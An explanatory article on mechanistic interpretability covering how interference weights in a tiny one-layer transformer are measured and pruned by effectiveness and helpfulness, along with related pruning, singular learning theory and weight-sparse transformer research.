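Finally, addition lets researchers check what every feature means. A grid of 100 by 100 squares shows a feature's activation for every pair of numbers, which fully describes its behaviour on the task. When the researchers had only examples from ordinary text, they made many mistakes, such as labelling a lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5. No comparable grid exists for harmful requests. Even without interference, a list of connections between mislabelled features would be hard to understand or, worse, might look convincing.

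The result is a circuit for one type of prompt. It doesn't show what the same features do in a recipe or a legal contract, where they may be active alongside features outside the selection.

### Features that depend on one token

A different restriction is to study only features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. Golimblevskaia and colleagues do this with WeightLens, a method that describes transcoder features without a large dataset or a language model to write the descriptions. It has three steps:

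1. Multiply a feature's encoder vector by the token embeddings and keep tokens with unusually large weights as candidates.
2. Find earlier features with unusually large virtual weights to the feature and add the tokens that describe them.
3. Run the model on the candidates and keep only the tokens that activate the feature.

In the second step, a connection counts as unusually large if it is more than three standard deviations from the mean. This excludes most but not all accidental weights. If the weights from one layer's 16,384 features were normally distributed, about 22 would exceed the cutoff on the positive side by chance. The third step is therefore important because it tests whether a token suggested by the weights actually activates the feature. This test needs only a short run for each candidate, so it doesn't depend on how often the token occurs in a dataset.

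WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Golimblevskaia and colleagues used a language model to judge these descriptions against those from methods that look at the texts on which a feature is most active. WeightLens descriptions were generally as clear or clearer, as measured by whether new texts written from them activated the feature. The other methods did better on whether the feature was active mainly on texts that fit the description, which suggests that many features also respond to context that WeightLens misses.

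In Gemma and Llama, fewer features passed the test in the middle layers than in the early layers. Few passed in layer 12 of Gemma, although only about six of its features are active at a time. Most features in that layer respond to very specific patterns in the context, so no single token activates them reliably. When WeightLens failed to describe a feature, methods based on example texts also tended to perform poorly. Some of the difficulty in reading global circuits may therefore come from features that are hard to describe, which removing interference weights wouldn't fix.

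## Have interference weights been measured in a trained language model?

Researchers have measured interference weights, but only in a very small model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (probably August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer, calculated all its virtual weights and measured how removing individual weights changed the loss. As far as they know, nobody had previously demonstrated an interference weight in a trained transformer this way. Earlier evidence from language models was indirect, such as connections that differed between two random seeds or connections between features that were never active together.

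### A model small enough to write out in full

The transformer has a residual stream of 256 dimensions, four attention heads, an MLP layer with 1,024 neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Of its 2.9 million parameters, about 2.1 million are in the two matrices that turn tokens into vectors and final vectors into logits. The researchers trained it on 98 million tokens of English text and computer code. Its loss on unseen text was 3.38 nats (natural-log units) per token, compared with 8.32 for a model that gives every token the same probability.

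The researchers left normalisation out of the model. A normalisation step divides a vector by a number that depends on that vector, so the strength of any path through it varies with the input. Without such steps, each path through the residual stream is a fixed product of matrices. The MLP layer is still nonlinear, so they trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to replace the layer.

They then expressed the model as virtual weights between tokens, positions in the text, transcoder features and logits. The input at each position is a list of 5,120 numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary and one for each of the 1,024 positions. The entries for the current token and its position are 1, and the rest are 0. In the names of the six families of weights, "Tokens" includes positions, and "OV" marks a path through an attention head.

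| Family | What one weight describes | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens → Logits | Effect of the current token on the logit of a possible next token | 21.0 million |
| Tokens → Features | Effect of the current token on a feature's input | 21.0 million |
| Features → Logits | Effect of an active feature on a logit | 16.8 million |
| Tokens → OV → Logits | Effect of a token that a head attends to on a logit | 83.9 million |
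| Tokens → OV → Features | Effect of a token that a head attends to on a feature's input | 83.9 million |
| QK | Effect of a pair of tokens on how much a head attends from one to the other | 104.9 million |

The two OV families and the QK family are the largest because each of the four heads has its own table. The total is about 331 million weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model.

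The expanded model runs in the same order as the original. The QK weights add up to attention scores, which a softmax turns into shares that sum to 1. Each head uses these shares to average the input lists of the tokens it attends to. The OV weights convert the average into effects on features and logits. A feature becomes active if its total input exceeds its threshold. Each logit is the sum of the contributions from the current token, the heads and the active features.

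The transcoder is the only part of the expanded model that doesn't match the original exactly, so the researchers take the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction, convert it to logits and add it at the end. With this error term, the expanded model reproduces the original's output on any text, however accurate the transcoder is. The researchers don't assign the error term to any weight, so the effect attributed to a weight into a feature excludes anything it does through the part of the MLP that the transcoder misses.

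### How much does a weight change the output?

The effectiveness of a weight is an estimate of how much the model's probabilities for the next token would change without it:

effectiveness = ½ · E[ Var_p(a) ]

Here *a* is the vector of the weight's contributions to each logit at a given point in the text. Var_p is the variance of these contributions, with each logit weighted by the probability *p* that the model gives its token. E is the average over all points in the text.

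The formula uses a variance because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. It must also weight tokens by probability, because raising a token's probability from one in a billion to two in a billion makes almost no difference. For small changes, the result is close to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The formula comes from the Fisher information, which describes how quickly a distribution changes when its parameters, here the logits, change.

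If a weight leads to a single logit, only one entry of *a* is nonzero, and the formula becomes

effectiveness = ½ · w² · E[ s² · p(1 − p) ]

where *w* is the virtual weight, *s* is the activation of its source and *p* is the probability of the target token. If the source is the current token, *s* is 1 when that token is present and 0 otherwise. If the source is a feature, *s* is the feature's activation. On a path through a head, *s* is the total attention that the head pays to the source token.

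A weight into a feature needs an extra step, because the feature passes the change on to many logits. If removing the weight changes the feature's activation by Δf, the effectiveness is

½ · E[ Δf² · Var_p(v) ]

where *v* lists the feature's own weights to the logits. To find Δf, the researchers subtract the weight's contribution from the feature's input and apply the threshold again. The formula therefore also covers weights that keep a feature switched off.

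Changing a QK weight changes a head's attention to several tokens at once, because the head's attention shares must sum to 1. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to one token, and a QK weight contributes 1 to that token's score. Without the weight, the share falls to 36% and the other tokens receive the remainder. The output changes only if those other tokens affect the logits differently from the first. The researchers' formula for QK weights is a rougher approximation, since it ignores features the shift would switch on or off.

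Effectiveness takes relatively little compute to calculate. For weights into logits, the average in the formula doesn't contain *w*, so one pass over the text is enough to collect the averages for every source-target pair. Multiplying each average by *w*²/2 then gives the effectiveness. The researchers scored all 331 million weights on about 537 million tokens. ERA and TWERA were earlier proxies for the same quantity.

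### Does the change make predictions better?

Helpfulness measures whether a weight improves or worsens predictions, which effectiveness can't show because it has no sign. Helpfulness is the average change in loss when the weight is removed, the same measurement that Olah and colleagues used in their toy models. A positive value means that predictions get worse without the weight.

For a weight into a single logit, there is an exact formula. The loss at one point in the text is log *Z* minus the logit of the correct next token, where *Z* is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Removing the weight lowers the target's logit by *sw*. The target's term makes up a share *p* of *Z*, and this term is now multiplied by e^(−sw), so *Z* as a whole is multiplied by 1 − p(1 − e^(−sw)). If the target happens to be the correct next token, the loss also rises by *sw*, because the correct token's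 own logit has fallen. Together this gives

helpfulness = E[ log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + s · w · 1(target is correct) ]

where the last factor is 1 if the target is the correct next token and 0 otherwise.

If the target never follows the source, the second term is always zero. A positive weight is then harmful whenever the source is present, because the logarithm is negative. A negative weight makes the logarithm positive and is helpful, because it suppresses a token that would be wrong.

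The size of the harm depends mostly on *p*. Take three weights from the same token, each with a value of 1. The effectiveness and helpfulness in this table are averages over the occasions when the source token is present:

| Target token | Model's probability for it | How often it is correct | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the source | 0.1% | 0% | 0.0005 | −0.0006 |
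| Predicted at the right rate | 20% | 20% | 0.080 | 0.065 |
| Predicted too often | 20% | 10% | 0.080 | −0.035 |

If the source makes up one token in 1,000, the averages over all text are 1,000 times smaller.

A list of virtual weights would show these three connections as equally strong. The first has far lower effectiveness than the other two, because its target has so little probability that changing its logit hardly matters. But effectiveness doesn't distinguish the other two, because it depends on the model's probabilities and not on which token is correct. The third weight has a plausible target and pushes its probability too high. It would become helpful if the target were correct more than about 13.5% of the time.

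### Why the sign takes so much data

Most weights have much smaller effects than these. For example, a model might have a weight of 0.1 to a token that it gives a probability of 1%, and that is correct 1% of the time. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.099 when the token is correct and lowers it by 0.00095 when it is not. These effects almost cancel, so removing the weight raises the loss by only about 0.00005 on average. The standard deviation of the individual changes is about 200 times that average.

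It takes roughly 170,000 occurrences of the source to be 95% confident that such an average is above zero. If the source makes up one token in 1,000, that means about 170 million tokens of text, more than the model's training set.

The whole model predicts better than assigning every token equal probability, by 4.94 nats per token. If the 331 million virtual weights shared that improvement equally, each would contribute 0.000000015 nats. The weight in the example contributes about three times that much, so it is not unusually small.

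Turner, Wu and Batson plotted the changes in loss for a selection of weights, in batches of 16,384 tokens. Many values fell well above zero and many well below, even for weights whose average was clearly positive. They used the entire training set for their worked examples and a billion tokens for random samples of weights. The exact formula keeps the amount of compute manageable for weights into logits. For the other families, the researchers say the measurement takes a lot of compute, and they made it only for selected weights.

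### The largest weight from "IN"

The researchers' first example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter whose name appears in capitals in the training data. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". The researchers split this prediction into three paths. The direct path from the current token and position scored "Mrs" highest, the path through attention scored "ely" highest, and the path through the MLP scored "ATION" highest. "E" had the highest overall score because all three paths scored it fairly highly.

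Any of those odd preferences might be useful in some other text. For example, "ATION" is a common ending, although "acetylcholination" isn't a word. But the largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", and that pair never occurs in the training data. By the formula for helpfulness, this positive weight can only make the training loss worse.

Because other paths keep the probability of "utions" low, the weight from "IN" to "utions" is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped far down the list and "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. The other top entries were also plausible capitalised continuations.

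The two rankings differ so much because weight size and effectiveness are distributed very differently. The weights from "IN" vary little in size, and the median is about a third of the maximum. Their effectiveness spans ten orders of magnitude, and the median is 10,000 times lower than the maximum. Even so, no gap in the distribution separates effective weights from ineffective ones, so any cutoff is a matter of judgement.

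The weight to "utions" is probably large because of superposition. There are 16.8 million direct weights from tokens to logits, but the two matrices that produce them have only 2.1 million parameters, which must also serve the attention and MLP paths. If training could have set each direct weight separately, nothing would have pushed this one up. Training may simply have ended too early, since the loss was still falling when it stopped. Longer training might well have shrunk this weight, but the 4,096 tokens would still have had to share 256 dimensions.

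The case is especially convincing because it doesn't depend on a dictionary. The model receives its input and produces its output in tokens, so nobody had to estimate what the units are. With dictionary features, a strange connection could mean that the researchers have misunderstood the feature, or that the feature mixes several meanings, but neither explanation applies to "IN" and "utions". The transcoder doesn't affect the measurement either. The error term gives the expanded model the same logits as the original, and removing a direct weight from a token subtracts a fixed amount from one of those logits, however the MLP is described.

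That independence is useful because researchers disagree about how far superposition explains what they see inside networks. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, who argues that ordinary, mostly fixable issues, rather than superposition, caused the polysemantic neurons in early studies. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. If he is right, interpretability may need dictionaries less than many researchers have assumed. But clean neurons wouldn't explain away the weight from "IN" to "utions", because the path between those two tokens doesn't go through any neurons.

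### Features for Chinese and French

The largest weights aren't always misleading. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights lead to the East Asian full stop and to tokens for the first bytes of Chinese characters. The small vocabulary has no single token for most of these characters, so the model assembles them from bytes. The feature's strongest negative weights lead to pieces of Latin-script text such as "European" and "fran". The large positive weights are very helpful, and sorting by effectiveness instead of size barely changes the list.

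Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective and harmful. Someone who inferred the feature's purpose from its raw weights would probably be wrong. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, as it did with "utions".

But sorting doesn't clean up this feature's list entirely. Most of its highly effective weights are helpful, yet its most harmful weights are scattered among them. We would expect this from the formulas, because to do much damage, a weight has to raise the probability of a token that is already plausible, like the third target in the table above, and such a weight is also effective. Filtering by effectiveness therefore leaves in the most harmful weights, even though it removes those that make no difference.

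### A feature controlled by negative weights

The measures can help explain a circuit inside the model, as the newline feature shows. Its position inputs cancel out, and its strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens. Its 50 strongest activations are all in repeated blocks of declarations, such as the lists of class members common in Java, TypeScript and C#. It predicts more newlines and other whitespace.

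The size of the direct weights is a poor guide to this feature. The feature is most active on the newline token, but the weight from that token is one of many weak positive weights. The largest positive weights come from positions, yet position doesn't explain the feature, because its direct and attention-based effects together never amount to more than about 30% of the input needed to activate it. A researcher who started with the largest weights would therefore try to explain the feature, wrongly, by where a token is in the text.

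Sorting by effectiveness or helpfulness instead puts the negative weights from whitespace tokens and the weight from the newline at the top. Position has been ruled out, so the only other input comes from the tokens that the heads attend to. The heads attend to pieces of code such as "public" and ");" whether the current token is a newline or other whitespace, so the direct weights determine which whitespace tokens the feature activates on.

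Suppose the feature needs a total input of at least 2.0 to activate, and the surrounding code supplies 2.5 through attention. A newline has a direct weight of 0.1, so the total is 2.6 and the feature is active. A run of spaces has a direct weight of −1.5, so the total is 1.0 and the feature stays off. The feature therefore prefers newlines mostly because other tokens have negative weights, and hardly at all because of the newline's own weight.

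This example also shows that the pattern extends beyond weights into logits. The largest QK weights and weights into features can also be unimportant, and sorting by effectiveness can bring out the ones that explain what a feature does. These weights are generally less effective and less helpful than weights into logits, because they affect the output only indirectly.

### A sample of 1,111 weights

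Selected examples can't show what is typical, so Turner, Wu and Batson also measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families, each over a billion tokens. They sampled about equally from each tenfold range of effectiveness ranks. A plain random sample of this size would probably have missed all of the 10,000 most effective weights. The drawback is that the proportion of helpful weights in this sample isn't the proportion in the model.

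Helpful and harmful weights occurred across the whole range of virtual weight sizes. The largest helpful weights were clearly larger than any harmful one in only some families. Size is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a weight is useful.

Helpfulness varied more regularly with effectiveness. Ineffective weights necessarily had a helpfulness near zero, moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective weights were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight in the sample.

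Some of the French feature's most effective weights are harmful, but they probably fall in the moderate range for the model as a whole, so they probably don't contradict this. The ranking compares weights only within that feature.

The researchers explain the pattern by how training works. Training has a strong incentive to correct the weights with the largest effects and little incentive to correct weights that barely reach the output. A short calculation makes this more precise. If a weight into a logit isn't too large, then approximately

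helpfulness = effectiveness − w × slope

where the slope is how fast the average loss rises when this one weight increases. If training could adjust every virtual weight separately, it would continue until each slope was zero. Each weight's helpfulness would then be about equal to its effectiveness, and no weight would be harmful.

Virtual weights can't be adjusted separately, so some slopes remain nonzero. A weight is harmful when its slope is steep enough to outweigh its effectiveness, so a more effective weight needs a steeper slope relative to its size to be harmful. Steeper slopes put more pressure on the shared parameters to change. Large harmful effects should therefore be rare in a well-trained model, though many small ones can remain.

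The sample is too small to rule out exceptions, because it could have missed a few harmful weights that are among the most effective in the model. For someone reading a circuit, the result is mainly useful for ranking connections. Those ranked highest by effectiveness are likely to be real, but further down, effectiveness alone doesn't show which ones are harmful.

### How far the findings reach

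The most important limit is that the model has only one layer. In a deeper model, a feature's effect can pass through many later layers, which may amplify it, cancel it or combine it with other effects. Features from all the layers also share one residual stream, so interference may be worse. This model also lacks normalisation steps, which would make the strength of each path depend on the input. The researchers chose a tiny model so that they could use their most accurate measurements, which they say don't scale well to frontier models, except perhaps for effects on logits.

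Helpfulness also depends on the text used to measure it. The training data consisted of documents labelled as English or code, so a weight that matters only for Arabic text would rarely have helped. A weight described as harmful in this study is harmful on average for this data, but might be useful on other text.

Turner, Wu and Batson also report that several of the transcoder's features are polysemantic, and they suspect that the four attention heads are as well. A feature that mixes French word endings with something else could have weights that look strange but serve its second meaning. The direct weights between tokens and logits avoid this problem, but they make up only about 5% of the virtual weights.

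Finally, the study tests each weight by removing it alone. As in the toy models, the effect of removing several weights together needn't equal the sum of their individual effects. For example, two harmful weights that offset each other may both look helpful, because removing either one leaves the other unopposed. Arora and colleagues point out that a complete causal account of *n* components would require running the model once for every possible subset, or 2ⁿ times. For 20 weights, that is more than a million runs.

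## Does removing interference weights leave a readable model?

Removing the least effective 70% of the one-layer transformer's virtual weights hardly changes its predictions, but leaves about 99 million weights. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson ranked all 331 million weights by effectiveness, an estimate of how much each weight changes the output, and removed them starting with the least effective. They measured the loss on text they had not used for training or ranking.

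| Share of weights kept | Number kept | Increase in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.00015 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

When only 1% of the weights remain, or 3.3 million, the pruned model has roughly as many weights as the original has parameters, and its predictions are much worse.

Removing the smallest weights first did more damage at every density. It was also worse within each family of weights, except for negative weights from features to logits. A ranking by size keeps large but useless weights, such as the one from "IN" to "utions".

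### What a hundredth of a nat means

The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The unpruned model's test loss of 3.38 nats corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of 3.4%, the same as choosing evenly among about 29 tokens. An increase of 0.011 nats lowers that probability by about 1% of its value. An increase of 0.070 nats lowers it by about 7%, which is like choosing evenly among 31 or 32 tokens.

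The whole model improves on uniform guessing by 4.94 nats, so 0.070 nats is only 1.4% of that improvement. This percentage may understate the damage, because the last improvements in loss take far more training than the first. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq suggests measuring the damage by how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as the damaged one. For the best SAE result he knew of, which used 16 million features on GPT-4, the answer was only a tenth of the original's training compute. Turner, Wu and Batson do not report this measure for their pruned model.

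Average loss can also hide serious damage on rare text. If pruning destroyed a circuit that matters at one token in 1,000, and each failure added 5 nats to the loss at that token, the average would rise by only 0.005 nats.

### How many weights are worth keeping?

Effectiveness doesn't separate helpful weights from harmful ones, so filtering by helpfulness (how much the loss rises without the weight) might leave fewer weights. Turner, Wu and Batson measured helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 weights. Of these, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect.

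Extrapolated to the whole model, the 47.6% figure amounts to about 158 million weights. Some of the positive values are probably noise, but tens of percent remain when the researchers count only weights whose confidence interval excludes zero. A filter that kept every helpful weight would therefore leave tens of millions to read for a single layer.

The number of weights that matter is much smaller when each is counted in proportion to how much it helps. An estimated 2.43% of the weights, about 8 million, account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6%, about 45 million, account for 99%. If the helpful weights were spread evenly across features, keeping 47.6% of the weights would leave each feature with about 1,950 weights to logits, while keeping 2.43% would leave about 100. A person can read a list of 100 tokens and form an idea of what a feature does.

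The smaller count is encouraging if the goal is to understand the model's main mechanisms, but it is less useful for ruling out a particular behaviour, because a weight that matters only on rare text has low average helpfulness, however important it is there. The estimate is also rough, because 2.43% of the sample is only about 190 weights, and a few unusually helpful ones could shift it noticeably.

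The sample also gives a reason to doubt that the effects of single weights are additive. Its positive values total 0.000144 nats and its negative values 0.0000112, which scale up to about 6.1 nats of help and 0.5 nats of harm across all 331 million weights. If effects were additive, keeping only the most helpful 13.6% of weights would lose 0.06 nats of help and remove all the harm, so the pruned model would beat the original by about 0.4 nats. Pruning did improve the toy network that Arora and colleagues tested, but an improvement this large would be surprising. The net total of 5.7 nats also exceeds the 4.94 nats that the whole model gains over uniform guessing. Sampling error or overlap between the weights' effects could explain the excess.

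### What older pruning methods say about joint effects

Researchers met the same problem when they first tried to make networks smaller. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, approximate the change in error from changing the parameters *u* by small amounts δu:

δE ≈ Σ gᵢ δuᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢ δuᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼ δuᵢ δuⱼ, with i ≠ j in the last sum

Here *g* is the slope of the error and *h* its curvature. They assume that training has reached a minimum, where the slopes are zero, and they ignore the last sum, which covers interactions. Deleting parameter *k* then costs

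½ · h_kk · u_k²

Effectiveness is the same formula applied to virtual weights. For a weight into a logit, the average in the effectiveness formula, E[s² · p(1 − p)], is exactly the curvature of the loss with respect to that weight. Under the older method, no deletion can reduce the error because slopes are treated as zero. But the slopes of virtual weights can stay nonzero even at a minimum, so some deletions do reduce it.

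Le Cun and colleagues tested their assumptions on a network with 2,578 parameters that recognizes handwritten digits. They predicted its error by adding up the estimated increase from deleting each parameter alone. The prediction matched the actual error well until they had deleted about 800 parameters, or 30%. Beyond that point the two diverged, partly because interactions between parameters, which the sum ignores, had become important. With retraining, they could delete about 60% of the parameters with almost no loss of performance.

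An example with two weights shows how large the interactions can be. Suppose both weights are 1, both curvatures are 1, and the interaction term *h*₁₂ is 0.9 because the two weights have nearly the same effect. Deleting either one raises the loss by 0.5, but deleting both raises it by 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.9. If *h*₁₂ is instead −0.9, because the weights largely cancel each other, deleting both raises the loss by only 0.1.

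Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, found strong interactions between weights in every problem they examined. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, accounts for these interactions and adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion. In the example with *h*₁₂ = 0.9, it would delete one weight and raise the other to 1.9, so the loss would rise by 0.095 instead of 0.5. They also trained a nine-weight network to compute XOR. Optimal Brain Surgeon chose a suitable weight to delete every time, while deleting the smallest weight, or the one that Optimal Brain Damage chose, sometimes left a network that could not relearn the task.

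Even this method scores the removal of one weight at a time. *Fast as CHITA* (2023) objects that such scores ignore the combined effect of removing several weights at once. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) notes that removing the least important weight can make the next one much more important.

This could bias the estimate in either direction. Two helpful weights that duplicate each other may both look dispensable, although the model needs one of them. But Turner, Wu and Batson removed weights without adjusting the rest, and an adjustment might let a much sparser model keep the same loss. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) describes a way to make this adjustment layer by layer, shifting the lost input onto correlated inputs that remain. The risk for interpretability is that the adjusted weights describe a new model with similar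 outputs instead of the original.

Hassibi and Stork had already hoped that pruning would make networks intelligible. On one of three small logic problems, they cut a network from 58 weights to 14 without losing accuracy, and thought the result was simple enough for people to recover the logical rules behind the data from it. Fourteen weights are easy to inspect one by one, unlike the millions that remain in the one-layer transformer.

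### Dense in one basis, sparse in another

Turner, Wu and Batson conclude that identifying interference weights is necessary for reading global circuits but not sufficient. They suspect that no other way of scoring weights would do much better, because pruning by effectiveness already leaves a fraction of weights close to the fraction that are helpful. They attribute the remaining difficulty to the basis, the set of units that the weights connect. The same computation can require many weights in one basis and few in another.

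Take a vocabulary of two French and two English words. Suppose a model has learned two rules: the next word is usually in the same language (strength 2), and nouns and verbs tend to alternate (strength 1). If a word pair follows a rule, the rule's strength is added to the weight, and if not, it is subtracted. The weights from the current word to the next are:

| Current word | chat (noun) | mange (verb) | cat (noun) | eats (verb) |
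|---|---|---|---|---|
| chat | 1 | 3 | −3 | −1 |
| mange | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| cat | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| eats | −1 | −3 | 3 | 1 |

All 16 weights are nonzero, and none of them is interference. Now describe each word by two numbers: +1 for French or −1 for English, and +1 for a noun or −1 for a verb. In this basis the table is

| | Language of next word | Part of speech of next word |
|---|---|---|
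| Language of current word | 2 | 0 |
| Part of speech of current word | 0 | −1 |

Two numbers now replace 16. The description also needs two labels per word, but the number of labels grows much more slowly than the number of weights. With 4,096 words, there would be 8,192 labels and 16.8 million weights between words.

Pruning the first table would not reveal the rules. Removing the eight smaller weights makes "chat" and "eats" equally likely after "chat", although the unpruned model prefers "chat" because it is in the same language.

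The example shows that a better basis can exist, but it doesn't show that this transformer has one. Turner, Wu and Batson mention languages and parts of speech as possible units but don't test them. Some of the density may also come from the transcoder's polysemantic features. Some of what a language model learns also has no general rule behind it. For example, "York" often follows "New" because of a name, not grammar, and a model that stores thousands of such facts may need thousands of separate weights in any readable basis.

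Effectiveness and helpfulness could help test a proposed basis. In a good basis, researchers could discard the vast majority of weights, and the few that remained would be helpful. But a short description may still be unreadable. For example, the model's two token matrices express all the direct weights between tokens and logits with an eighth as many numbers, yet the 256 axes of the residual stream need not be interpretable.

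### Do 158 million helpful weights mean 158 million mechanisms?

The number of helpful weights probably overstates how much there is to understand. There are about 54 helpful virtual weights for each parameter of the original model, so training can't have set them all independently.

The count of helpful weights also depends on an arbitrary choice between tables of weights that describe the same model. Adding 1 to all the weights from one token to the logits leaves the predictions unchanged, but it changes the effectiveness and helpfulness of each of those weights. If they were all 0 before, removing one had no effect, but after the addition, removing any one of them changes the predictions.

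Singular learning theory, which studies models in which many parameter settings compute the same function, offers an effective parameter count that depends less on how the model is written down. Its central measure, the local learning coefficient λ, describes the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted the measure to individual trained networks. If each of *N* parameters affects the loss quadratically and independently, λ is *N*/2, so 2λ serves as an effective number of parameters.

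*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports that, in the toy model that stores features in two dimensions, λ is 7 when the network stores five of six features as a pentagon and 8.5 when it stores all six as a hexagon. Storing the sixth feature therefore raises the effective number of parameters, 2λ, only from 14 to 17, while the number of nonzero virtual weights rises from 25 to 36. Two of the three added parameters are for the feature's direction and one is for its bias.

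In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) conjecture that a description free of such redundancy would need only this effective number of parameters. Because λ is defined only at a minimum, they replace the training loss with a measure of how far the outputs move from those of the trained network, which is zero, its minimum, at the trained parameters. They also keep ε above zero so that functions that differ only by noise count as the same, but how to choose ε remains open.

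### Where quadratic estimates fail

Singular learning theory is also the source of an objection to effectiveness itself. Effectiveness uses second derivatives, which describe the loss as a quadratic bowl, and Lau and colleagues stress that a network's loss doesn't have this shape near its minima. Suppose a virtual weight is the product of two parameters, *a* and *b*, its correct value is 0, and the loss is (*ab*)². At *a* = *b* = 0, all the second derivatives are zero, so neither parameter matters according to a quadratic estimate, but changing both raises the loss.

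*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) compares the number of directions with nonzero curvature to 2λ in a model that must match a target matrix with the product of two smaller ones. Virtual weights are also products of matrices. The number of directions never exceeded 2λ, and it was lower at one of the three solutions examined, because λ also captures effects that second derivatives miss. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) derives the same limitation of second derivatives by splitting the loss near a minimum into a quadratic part and a remainder, which can also contribute to λ.

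The objection applies more to counting parameters than to ranking single virtual weights. For a weight into a logit, the curvature E[s² · p(1 − p)] is zero only if the source is never active, in which case the weight does nothing. But the quadratic estimate can be far too low when a weight strongly suppresses a token. Suppose a weight of −8 keeps a token's probability at 0.01%, and removing it would raise the probability to about 23%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two output distributions is about 0.26 nats, but the effectiveness formula gives 0.0032. Pruning by effectiveness could therefore remove an important negative weight too early. The exact formula for helpfulness doesn't have this problem.

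Turner, Wu and Batson accept that effectiveness is a concept from the quadratic picture, and they don't claim to measure the model's effective number of parameters. Estimating that number may be feasible for a network of this size, since Lau and colleagues' method matched the known values in purely linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. The true values are unknown for ordinary networks, so Lau and colleagues mainly compare estimates between similar models.

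## Can networks or dictionaries be trained to have fewer interference weights?

Training can produce models and dictionaries with far fewer connections than usual, but so far only at small scale, and a sparse description of a model can still be inaccurate. Pruning the one-layer transformer after training left too many weights to read, which the researchers attributed to the units those weights connect. The methods in this section let the units change too. Some train a new model whose weights are mostly zero, some train a dictionary whose features have few connections, and others split an existing model's weights into parts.

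### A model with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they kept the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started from a dense model and gradually lowered the share of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also limited activations, but less strictly, leaving about one in four nonzero.

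A neuron in a weight-sparse model can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, meaning the individual numbers in its vector. If an earlier neuron writes to no channel that a later one reads, the virtual weight between them is exactly zero. In a stream with 2,048 channels, the width in most of these experiments, a neuron that writes to four random channels and another that reads from four random channels share a channel in only about 0.8% of cases. Training doesn't choose channels at random, so the true share will differ. In a dense model, nearly every such pair has a nonzero virtual weight. Researchers don't have to decide whether the sparse model's zero-weight connections are safe to delete, because the model already runs without them.

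The models also have a separate table that contributes directly to the logits, with one entry for each pair of current and next token. Training can set each entry independently, so the table should not contain accidental weights like the one from "IN" to "utions", even though it is dense.

### Circuits for Python tasks

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must continue a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and "+=" if it is a string.

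For each task, a pruning algorithm searches for the smallest circuit that reaches a set loss, usually 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the correct answer. The algorithm learns which nodes to keep and freezes the rest at their average activation over the training data. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes one channel of the residual stream, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

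These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Deleting only a circuit's nodes severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. The first MLP layer computes a number that is positive on any opening quotation mark, and another that is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the "any mark" number to find where the string began and copies the "double or single" number to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit's two MLP neurons and two attention channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the model, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find this circuit from the weights alone, without starting from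 a task.

They are less optimistic about a circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the simplified description leaves out another 59 channels and neurons, which have 1,217 edges.

This circuit did allow predictions about new inputs. It estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02. The researchers therefore expected the model to treat long nested lists as flat, and the unpruned model did. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment. A global circuit should support this kind of prediction, and Leo Gao described the circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent" when he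 announced the work in November 2025.

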